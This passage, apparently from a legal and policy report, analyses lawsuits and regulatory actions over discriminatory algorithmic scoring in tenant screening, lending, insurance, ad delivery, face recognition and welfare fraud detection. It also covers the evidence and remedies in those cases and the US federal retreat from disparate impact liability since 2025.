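The validation condition is stricter than New York City's audit rule in one respect, because SafeRent cannot score voucher holders until somebody else has approved the score. But the condition does not define "valid" or set a minimum impact ratio, so a score could be approved and still lead landlords to reject far more black voucher holders than white ones. SafeRent is also still allowed to give landlords ordinary credit scores from other companies, so they can keep rejecting voucher holders for the same bad credit.

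### A filter with the landlord's settings

When SafeRent was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, it went to trial in Connecticut over a different product, CrimSAFE, which searches for applicants' criminal records. The landlord chooses which offences count, how serious they must be and how old they can be, up to 99 years for convictions and seven years for charges.

In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, could live with her. The tenant-screening tool CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found" for Mikhail, and the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection. Arroyo argued that using criminal records in this way had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

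The judge in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* ruled for the vendor on the housing claims after a ten-day trial (Bryant, 2023). Six days later, Kelley let the SafeRent case continue. She said the Connecticut decision differed because it followed a full examination of the evidence and concerned a different product.

The appeals court upheld the result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2026), but for a slightly different reason. It held that the Fair Housing Act excludes no type of defendant, so a screening vendor can be liable. But the plaintiff must show that the vendor directly caused the loss of housing, not just that the harm was foreseeable. WinnResidential had chosen the settings, decided which staff could see the details and made the final decision. CrimSAFE's report also included an instruction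 for staff to check whether the records applied to the applicant.

Arroyo compared CoreLogic to a biased supervisor whose false report leads a manager to sack somebody. The court answered that CoreLogic had supplied accurate information using the landlord's criteria. The landlord did choose the criteria, but the on-site agent, who could not see the record, ignored the instruction to check it and told Arroyo that her son had been rejected. WinnResidential had earlier said that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. A vendor can apparently strengthen its defence by offering more settings and printing a warning, whether or not landlords' staff follow it.

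The decision binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts. It might not protect a vendor whose product works like the SafeRent Score. Landlords using that product also set the minimum score, but only the vendor decides what the score means. In the Workday case, Judge Lin similarly distinguished a spreadsheet that applies an employer's rule from software that recommends candidates.

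The appeals court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, because the money an organisation spends opposing a practice does not count as an injury. The ruling could make claims about algorithms harder to bring, since a rejected tenant is less likely than an organisation to have the money and expertise to investigate an algorithm.

### A student lender and colleges' default rates

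Earnest, an American student loan company, used a model that scored applicants partly on the default rate among borrowers from their college. Suppose two graduates have the same income, savings and credit record, but 12% of borrowers from one college default and 3% from the other. The first graduate gets a lower score because of other people's defaults. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged in an *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this input made Earnest's model more likely to penalise black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest stopped using it in that model in September 2017. Upstart's use of educational data had raised similar concerns.

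The attorney general made several other allegations:

- Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model without a written policy on when to do so.
- Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce decisions from its earlier lending, which could have carried over any bias in them.
- Until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected non-citizens without a green card before anyone assessed whether they could repay.
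- Some rejection letters gave the wrong reason, because the menu that staff chose from left out factors such as the college's default rate.

Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certificate. The attorney general treated the failure to take these precautions as an unfair business practice under the state's consumer protection law. Under that theory, a lender could break the law by not checking for a disparity, even if nobody had proved that one existed. Earnest settled, so no court has ruled on the theory in this case.

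DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the announcement to 10 July 2025. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It must now test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update. It must also keep records of lending decisions for four years and an inventory of each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results. After a first compliance report, it must report to the attorney general every year for three more years.

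These duties are more detailed than SafeRent's and cover the whole lending process, but Earnest runs the tests itself. The agreement bans the default-rate input, a college-ranking input and the green-card rule. For everything else, it sets no maximum gap between groups, so Earnest and the attorney general could still disagree about whether a test result is acceptable.

### Slow insurance claims

In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off the Illinois townhouses of Riian Wynn and her neighbours. Wynn, who is black, and a white neighbour, both insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day. According to the complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm*, Wynn had to provide more documents, waited about three months longer and received less coverage than the neighbour. This comes close to an unplanned matched-pair test, though one pair cannot show why the two claims went differently.

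Wynn and another black homeowner, Jacqueline Huskey, blame software that predicts which claims may be fraudulent and sends them for extra checks. They allege that it uses inputs correlated with race or learns from biased records. Such a system could also reinforce its own bias, as predictive policing can.

Their statistics come from a 2021 survey of about 800 Midwestern State Farm customers, which the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) describes:

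| | White customers | Black customers | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for more documents | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Customer dealt with staff at least three times | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The first two gaps are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the third is not. The ratio of the rates for claims processed within a month is 0.77, just under the four-fifths benchmark. But these percentages do not account for the type or size of the claim. If black customers had more complicated damage, their claims might have taken longer under any system. The survey also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of State Farm's staff.

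The survey was not fully independent of the lawsuit. NYU School of Law says that Deborah Archer, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, led the research with help from the polling company YouGov. The figures may still be right, but State Farm's own claims data would be much better evidence.

In September 2023 the court let one claim continue, under a part of the Fair Housing Act that forbids discrimination in services connected with housing. It dismissed a claim that State Farm had made homes unavailable, and another under a section that does not cover insurers. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reports that the court then limited the first round of evidence to the tools that separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. In January 2025 the court refused the plaintiffs' request to make State Farm hand over more evidence. The two sides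 were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, and no court seems to have decided since then whether the tools discriminate.

### Who sees an advertisement

Discrimination can also begin before anyone applies, if software decides who sees advertisements for homes or jobs. Facebook runs an auction for each advertising space. The result depends on each advertiser's bid and on the software's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. If women have clicked on similar advertisements less often, the software may show women fewer of them, even when the advertiser has asked to reach everybody. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements with the same targeting and found that Facebook delivered them to audiences with very different mixes of race and sex.

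In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. Meta admitted no liability. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to withdraw a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements in the United States. The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which works in five steps:

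1. The advertiser chooses its audience, and the system estimates the mix of men and women and of racial groups among the people eligible to see the advertisement.
2. Facebook starts showing the advertisement through its usual auctions.
3. Once enough people have seen it, VRS compares the actual audience with the eligible one. It estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
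4. If the two audiences differ too much, VRS adjusts the advertisement's value in later auctions so that Facebook shows it more often to the kinds of users it has been missing.
5. VRS keeps measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends.

Suppose women make up half of the eligible audience but receive only 3,500 of the first 10,000 showings. Their share is 35% instead of 50%, a variance of 15 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. The consultancy Guidehouse was to check the figures. Meta's engineers reported in 2023 that the system had significantly reduced the variance in housing advertisements.

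Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They confirmed that it reduced variance, but found that it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the target. In the example, Meta could eliminate the variance by cutting men's showings to 3,500, which would not help any women. Because the target counts showings rather than people, Meta could also reduce the variance by showing the advertisement repeatedly to the same women.

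The settlement, which required Meta to run VRS, was due to expire in June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS.

The settlement did not apply in Europe, where the campaign group Global Witness ran tests by buying job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In one Dutch test, about 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had unlawfully discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. That October, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, found that Facebook's delivery system discriminated indirectly by sex. Neither body can force Meta to comply, but both found discrimination, whereas the American settlement did not determine whether Meta had broken the law.

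### Who has the evidence

The European complaints succeeded without any of Meta's internal records. Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw each advertisement, so anyone who buys a few can measure the gap between the sexes. It does not report race, so racial gaps are much harder for outsiders to test.

Lenders have the most complete records. The same company usually receives the application, calculates the score, sets the price and collects the repayments. Federal law also requires it to keep application records and give reasons for a rejection. An investigator can therefore check whether an input such as a college's default rate predicts repayment well enough to justify the disparity it causes. The main gaps in the records are applicants' race and how rejected applicants would have repaid.

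The evidence needed to test tenant screening for bias is split among three parties. The vendor calculates the score, the landlord makes the decision and later learns whether the tenant pays, and the housing agency knows who has a voucher. Perhaps none of them has reliable data on race. The SafeRent settlement therefore required applicants claiming under its race-based part to state under penalty of perjury that they were black or Hispanic, and it allowed the administrator to ask housing agencies to confirm who had held vouchers. Many landlords also have too few applicants for a useful test, so a test would have to combine records from several landlords.

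State Farm should have most of the records needed to compare similar claims, but the customers suing it could not see those records and had to begin with a survey. The attorney general avoided this obstacle with Earnest because she could investigate the company before deciding whether to sue. Her agreement requires Earnest to keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and any later default, which would make a future disparity much easier to prove.

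## Claims against public authorities

The private claims over housing, credit and insurance needed some evidence that a system treated one group worse. A public authority can lose in court without such evidence, because some laws require it to find out whether its software is biased.

### A police force that had not checked

Between 2017 and 2019, South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events. The software, NEC's NeoFace Watch, compared passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an officer to possible matches. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in the first two years. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued the police force because he believed the software had scanned his face twice.

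One of his claims relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of Britain's Equality Act, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The High Court rejected this claim because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that this was "to put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority does not overlook possible bias, and an authority that has never checked for bias will usually have no evidence of it. Bridges therefore had to show only that the force had failed to make reasonable enquiries.

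The court rejected four defences:

- **Officers check every alert.** People also make mistakes when identifying strangers, and checking alerts does not tell the force whether its software is biased.
- **The vendor vouched for the software.** A manager from an NEC subsidiary said the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC would not release the details. The court accepted that secrecy might be understandable commercially, but the force could not delegate its duty to the vendor.
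- **It was only a trial.** The court thought that gathering information about bias was, if anything, more important during a trial.
- **The force's own figures showed no bias.** An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and found almost the same ethnic mix among the correct ones as among the false ones.

The officer's figures could not show whether the system was racially biased, because the force had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% concerned white people and about three concerned people from other groups. These alerts are compatible with bias in either direction, depending on how many of the people scanned were not white. If 100,000 people had walked past the cameras and 1,000 of them were not white, the false alert rate would have been 0.30% for those 1,000 and 0.21% for white people. If 10,000 were not white, the rates would have been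 0.03% and 0.23%.

The figures by sex were less reassuring than the officer suggested. False alerts made up 82% of the alerts for women and 66% of those for men. This gap would be statistically significant if the alerts were independent, but many of the false alerts for women involved the same two faces on the watchlist.

After *Bridges*, a British authority that buys such software needs to test it, or have it tested independently, before using it and again as circumstances change. The Court of Appeal did not set a maximum gap between groups. An authority that measures a gap and considers it properly may meet the duty and still use the software, although people the software disadvantages could bring a separate claim for indirect discrimination.

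Bridges won a declaration that the force had breached the equality duty, and that its use of the technology lacked a sufficient legal basis and an adequate data protection assessment. He received no damages. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later jointly commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, and the force resumed live face recognition in 2023.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

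The Dutch tax authority also used nationality without adequate justification, but its mistakes did far more damage. Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare benefit in advance and must later show that they were entitled to it. From 2013, the authority used a risk model to score applications. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for checking, who did not learn why the model had selected them.

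One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model could therefore give a foreign parent a higher score than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical. The authority stopped using this input in 2018, though other inputs, such as income, could still act as proxies for citizenship.

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality both as an indicator in its risk model and to look for organised fraud. The regulator called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people suspected of fraud, where officials had sometimes treated a person's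 nationality or appearance as a sign of risk.

#### What the model did not cause

The model affected which parents were checked, but the authority set repayments by treating the benefit as all or nothing. If a parent received €12,000 in a year and could prove she had paid only €1,200 of her required €1,500 contribution, the authority could demand the whole €12,000. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing contribution, she would have owed €2,400. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom it accused, often on thin evidence, of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

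The model also did not select every victim. In the best-known investigation, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families in 2014 because they used a childcare agency in Eindhoven that officials suspected of wrongdoing. Many of the families had a migrant background. Officials did not need a score from the model to make that decision.

A perfectly fair model would therefore have spread the harm more evenly without preventing it. Lenient repayment rules would have greatly reduced the harm from a biased model, though foreign parents would still have faced more checks. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

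The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. They do not have to prove that the model selected them or that the authority discriminated against them, which is sensible because most could not have found out. The regulator's fines only moved money from one part of the state to another.

### The French family benefits score

A French case may decide whether a welfare risk score is unlawful even when nationality is not an input. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) runs France's family benefits system. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, and the score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid. Staff use the score to choose some of the files they check, and a check can include a home visit.

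In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. Ten more have since joined the case (La Quadrature du Net, *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026).

CNAF published the code of a new version on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' latest brief, lists the odds ratios for many of the inputs. Inputs with an odds ratio above 1 raise the score, and those with a ratio below 1 lower it. There are two models, one for months when CNAF used a system that pre-fills people's income and one for months when it did not.

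| Household's circumstances | Odds ratio without pre-filled income | Odds ratio with it |
|---|---|---|
| Receives over €250 a month of in-work benefit | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Receives over €1,400 a month in benefits overall | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Has a child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Claimant's partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Earns twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If a household has an estimated risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the risk to 23%, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to about 5%.

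The claimants argue that some of these inputs amount to direct discrimination because they concern family situation or economic vulnerability, which are both protected grounds under French law. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants' answer is partly convincing, because selecting a family for a check based on its number of children may treat it worse, even though using that number to calculate a payment does not.

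#### Who gets the highest scores

The evidence of indirect discrimination comes from CNAF. In October 2025, its statisticians compared households in the top 5% of scores with all households. Single parents, particularly single mothers, were over-represented in the top group, as were households where the benefit recipient or their partner came from outside the EU. This was true of both the old and new models, although the claimants' list of inputs that raise the score does not include nationality.

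CNAF objects that its study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination. The claimants reply that the study covered every household, so it has no sampling error, and that nearly all the households checked because of their score are in the top 5% of scores. Such checks reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021, so a group over-represented in the top 5% could in principle be less over-represented in the top 1.9%. But for the old model the study also counted the people actually checked, and La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* found that most groups' shares of those people were similar to their shares of the top 5%.

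The study does not establish whether the disparity is justified. CNAF says the model tends by design to select low-income households more often than better-off ones, and that choosing files at random or by the largest payments would also affect some groups more than others. Low earners whose income changes often may receive more incorrect payments. To test this, the court would need to know how often checks find an error in each group, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions measured for its advances model. It would also need to know whether a simpler method would recover almost as much money.

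Who has to provide this evidence could decide the case. Under French law, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant once a claimant presents facts suggesting discrimination. CNAF argues that this rule does not help organisations that represent no identified victim. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, who heads France's equality body, told the court that CNAF had not shown that checking protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate.

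#### Whether a score is a decision

The claimants also rely on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. CNAF says its staff decide whom to check. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be such a decision if another organisation relies on it heavily.

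CNAF's figures for the share of people checked within 12 months can support either side:

| Score | Share checked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF stresses that 37% of the people with the highest scores were not checked, while La Quadrature du Net stresses that people with higher scores were more likely to be checked. The figures mix different kinds of check and combine local offices with different cut-offs. The claimants quote stronger evidence from the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, which record that staff check almost all the files in the top 1%.

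The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the Court of Justice, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The Conseil d'État does not seem to have ruled by early December. CNAF's ethics committee had already discussed random checks as an alternative, and its minutes, published by CNAF (2025), include a warning that a debate about them will be hard to avoid.

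### Austria's published penalties

Austria's public employment service designed a model to sort jobseekers by their chance of finding work. In 2018 the model's developers published coefficients for one version, which show directly how much belonging to a group changed the estimate:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Woman with caring duties (additional) | −0.15 | 0.86 |
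| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 0.51 |

If the model estimated that a man had a 67% chance of finding work soon, it would estimate 64% for an otherwise identical woman, or 60% if she had caring duties. The model did not apply the penalty for caring duties to men. The threshold for the group with good prospects was 66%, so the woman would drop into the middle group.

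That could have helped her, because the service planned to spend the most on training for the middle group. The greater danger was a separate long-term estimate that could move people into a group with cheaper support. The service defended the coefficients as accurately describing the labour market. But if employers discriminate against older women, an accurate model predicts the effects of that discrimination, and a service that uses the model to ration training may make those effects worse.

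The country's data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a court overturned the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court, citing *SCHUFA*, sent the case back to have it examined more closely how heavily advisers would rely on the score. As with the French claim under Article 22, no one had to prove that the coefficients were discriminatory.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

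In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours over a theft he had not committed, of watches worth $3,800 from a shop. The Michigan State Police had searched a grainy image from the shop's security video against a database, and the facial recognition software had returned an old driving licence photo of Williams as its ninth-best match.

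Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked him out. Her identification added little evidence, because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video, and she was looking for the same resemblance.

Williams sued in 2021 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. His main federal claim was that police had arrested him without probable cause, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. That claim did not require him to prove that the software made more mistakes with black faces, though he also alleged race discrimination under Michigan law.

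In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules:

- Police may not arrest somebody on the basis of a face recognition result alone.
- They may not put a person in a photo line-up solely because of such a result. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
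- The department must review cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, but the agreement does not require Detroit to measure the software's error rates by race. The evidence rule should protect people of every race from a false match, but if the software suggests innocent black people more often than other innocent people, police may still investigate them more often.

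### How the remedies differ

| Route | What the claimant has to show | What a successful claim can bring |
|---|---|---|
| British equality duty | The authority did not properly consider possible discrimination | A declaration, or an order setting the decision aside |
| European data protection law | The authority used personal data unlawfully | A fine or ban from the regulator, and compensation for proven damage |
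| French judicial review | The policy is unlawful | Its withdrawal |
| American damages claim | The authority violated the claimant's own rights | Money, and sometimes new rules through a settlement |

Judicial review is well suited to challenging a practice that affects many people slightly. A French family asked a few extra questions may have suffered too little to justify suing for money, but a coalition can challenge the whole scoring system without naming a victim. In the United States, by contrast, the appeals court in the CoreLogic case held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue.

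Damages claims work better for serious individual losses, such as Williams's, than for general disparities. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional discrimination but not disparate impact alone, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a police recruitment test. A claimant who cannot prove intent has to find a statute that covers the disparity or show that the authority violated another right.

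### Getting the code or the data

Public bodies have to answer requests for documents that private vendors can usually ignore. La Quadrature du Net used such a request to obtain the inputs and odds ratios of CNAF's 2010 and 2014 models. On 28 January 2026, it asked for the 2018 version, which was in use when the lawsuit began, and was still waiting when it filed its brief two days later. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity.

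With a model's code, an outsider can change one input and recalculate a household's score, but cannot tell how many single mothers or foreigners have the inputs that raise it. The evidence about those groups in France came from CNAF's internal study, which the agency had given to an ethics committee that includes some of the claimants.

Sweden's social insurance agency would not reveal how its model selected parents for checks on benefits for looking after sick children. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained an inspectorate's data on about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, roughly 1,000 of them chosen at random. They found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, and people with low incomes or no degree. The random group showed how often people made errors when no model had chosen them, a comparison still missing in France.

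## Test results in court and the change in US federal policy

The journalists in Sweden needed an inspectorate's data to see how a model treated different groups. In an American lawsuit, the defendant may already have this kind of information in a test report from before the model's release. The report can help either side, depending on what it contains and whether the plaintiff ever sees it. Federal agencies can demand these reports without suing, but since 2025 they have been giving up disparate impact claims.

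### One report at three steps

Suppose that before release, the vendor of the screening tool in the earlier example wrote a report with the tool's selection rates, a validation study, and results for the second model, which the vendor trained but decided not to use. An employer buys the tool, and a woman from group B sues the vendor and the employer after being rejected.

The selection rates help her with the first step. The tool advanced 40% of group A and 28% of group B, and the vendor will have trouble disputing a method it chose. But the vendor's test applicants may have differed from the employer's applicants, so she will also want selection rates for the job she applied for.

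The validation study may help the defendants with the second step. Suppose it compared the scores of 120 payroll clerks with their supervisors' ratings a year later and found a correlation of 0.25. The scores would account for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, but a correlation that strong would occur less than 1% of the time if the scores had no real connection with performance. The Uniform Guidelines generally call for significance at the 5% level and set no minimum correlation. With only 40 clerks, the same correlation would not be significant.

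Courts also look at how a company conducted its validation study. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that a paper mill had commissioned four months before trial. The expert spent half a day at the plant and left the rest of the work to mill officials. They had supervisors rank employees by a standard that the Court called "vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". The study also concentrated on higher-level jobs, although the mill used the tests to choose entry-level workers. A vendor that had validated its tool only on call-centre staff would have a similar problem if an employer used it to choose payroll clerks.

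At the third step, the plaintiff can point to the second model, which had an impact ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.70 and was about as accurate. She would normally have to pay an expert to build an alternative, but the vendor has already built one. If the vendor rejected the model because its advantage disappeared with new applicants, that was sensible. It would look much worse if an email showed that the vendor rejected it to avoid delaying the launch. The employer has a separate defence because under Title VII it is liable at this step only if it refused to adopt the alternative, and it cannot easily have refused a model that nobody mentioned.

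### Who gets to see the report

Before an American trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and data, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

A report on bias tests is probably privileged if the vendor's lawyer hired a statistician to help her advise on legal risk, but probably not if a data scientist ran the same tests as part of the ordinary release checklist. When a report serves both legal and business purposes, as many do, the federal appeals court for California asks which was primary. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the magistrate judge found that Workday's bias tests of one feature were privileged.

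The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiff's expert can recalculate the ratio of 0.70 if she can get the applicant records. Recreating the second model is much harder because it takes the training data and a lot of work. Privilege over a test report may therefore hurt plaintiffs most at the third step.

A defendant also can't show the court the favourable half of a privileged report and withhold the rest. If the vendor relies on its validation study, it may have to disclose the analysis of the second model too. A cautious company could test privately through its lawyers, fix what it finds and then commission a second test for publication. This helps applicants if the fixes are real, but the public sees only the last result.

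### The incentive not to test

Testing for bias can produce records that a company has to hand over in a lawsuit, such as a damaging report or evidence that it rejected a fairer model. If the company finds a gap between groups and does nothing, it is in a worse position than if it had never tested, because the plaintiff can argue that it knowingly let the harm continue.

Not knowing about a disparity is a poor defence, however, because disparate impact doesn't require intent and the applicant records exist whether or not anyone has analysed them. Delay also increases the possible damages. If the employer screens 10,000 people a year in the same proportions, the second model would advance 180 more people from group B each year.

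Congress tried to remove this disincentive for lenders in 1996. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the results of a lender's "self-test" are privileged if the lender takes appropriate corrective action. But the regulation limits the privilege to tests that create new information, such as sending matched pairs of testers to a branch. Submitting invented applications to a language model arguably qualifies, but calculating approval rates from existing loan files does not. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. Title VII has no equivalent privilege for employers.

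### Rules that give credit for testing

Under California's employment regulations, "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts" is relevant to a claim or defence. A court can also consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the effort, the results, and how the employer responded. An old test done for a different job would therefore do little to help the employer's defence, and a good test that the employer ignored might count against the employer.

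Colorado's act, since replaced, would have presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it carried out the required assessments. The Massachusetts action against Earnest and the British decision in *Bridges* both treated a failure to test as a breach in itself.

Federal employment law gives employers less credit for testing. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer's "good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII" can protect it from punitive damages when its managers intentionally discriminate. This protection doesn't help in disparate impact cases, where punitive damages aren't available.

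The EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which are separate from the Uniform Guidelines, used to protect employers that analysed their own practices, found a likely adverse effect and took reasonable action to correct it. The agency rescinded the guidelines in 2026. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, it considered them obsolete and thought they set unequal standards for majority-group employees. An employer that switches to the second model now has one fewer defence if rejected applicants from group A rely on *Ricci*.

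### What the federal government has changed

Congress makes statutes, and only Congress or the courts can remove a right that a statute gives. Agencies write regulations to carry out statutes, and can usually repeal those regulations by following a set procedure. Enforcement policy is an agency's choice of which cases to pursue, and the agency can change it immediately. Most federal changes since 2025 concern regulations and enforcement policy.

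The changes in federal policy began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* says the order also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift existing orders won on disparate impact claims.

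| Law | Federal change | Position in early December 2026 | Disparate impact claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | EEOC stopped investigating charges based only on disparate impact | In effect since 30 September 2025 | Private lawsuits |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its rules | In effect since 10 December 2025 | None by private plaintiffs |
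| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer finance agency removed the "effects test" | In effect since 21 July 2026 | Private lawsuits, if courts reject the agency's reading |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing department proposed removing its rules | No final rule seems to have followed | Private lawsuits |

States can also bring claims under their own laws in all four areas.

#### Jobs

An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. The agency can investigate and demand the employer's records at no cost to the applicant. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the EEOC no longer does so for charges based solely on disparate impact. The applicant can still get a notice allowing a lawsuit and then has 90 days to sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class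 Action* (2025) points out that the order does not affect private cases such as *Mobley*.

The EEOC has also taken down its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools, according to National Law Review. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Former federal employment officials dispute the opinion's reasoning because it relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone and, they say, overlooks how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

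#### Federally funded programmes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as police forces and universities. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted its ban on "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of" discriminating by race or national origin. It did so without first inviting public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants.

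The regulation mattered more under Title VI than in employment, because the Supreme Court has held that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the court also held that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate impact regulations. If a police force funded by the Department of Justice used face recognition that misidentified black people more often, only the department could have acted on the disparity under its rules, and it no longer can. The practical loss may be modest, because the department calls its enforcement since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". The department's rule applies only to organisations it funds, but in August 2026 the housing department proposed a similar change for its own recipients.

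#### Credit

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule amends Regulation B, which implements the act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The effects test for disparate impact had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

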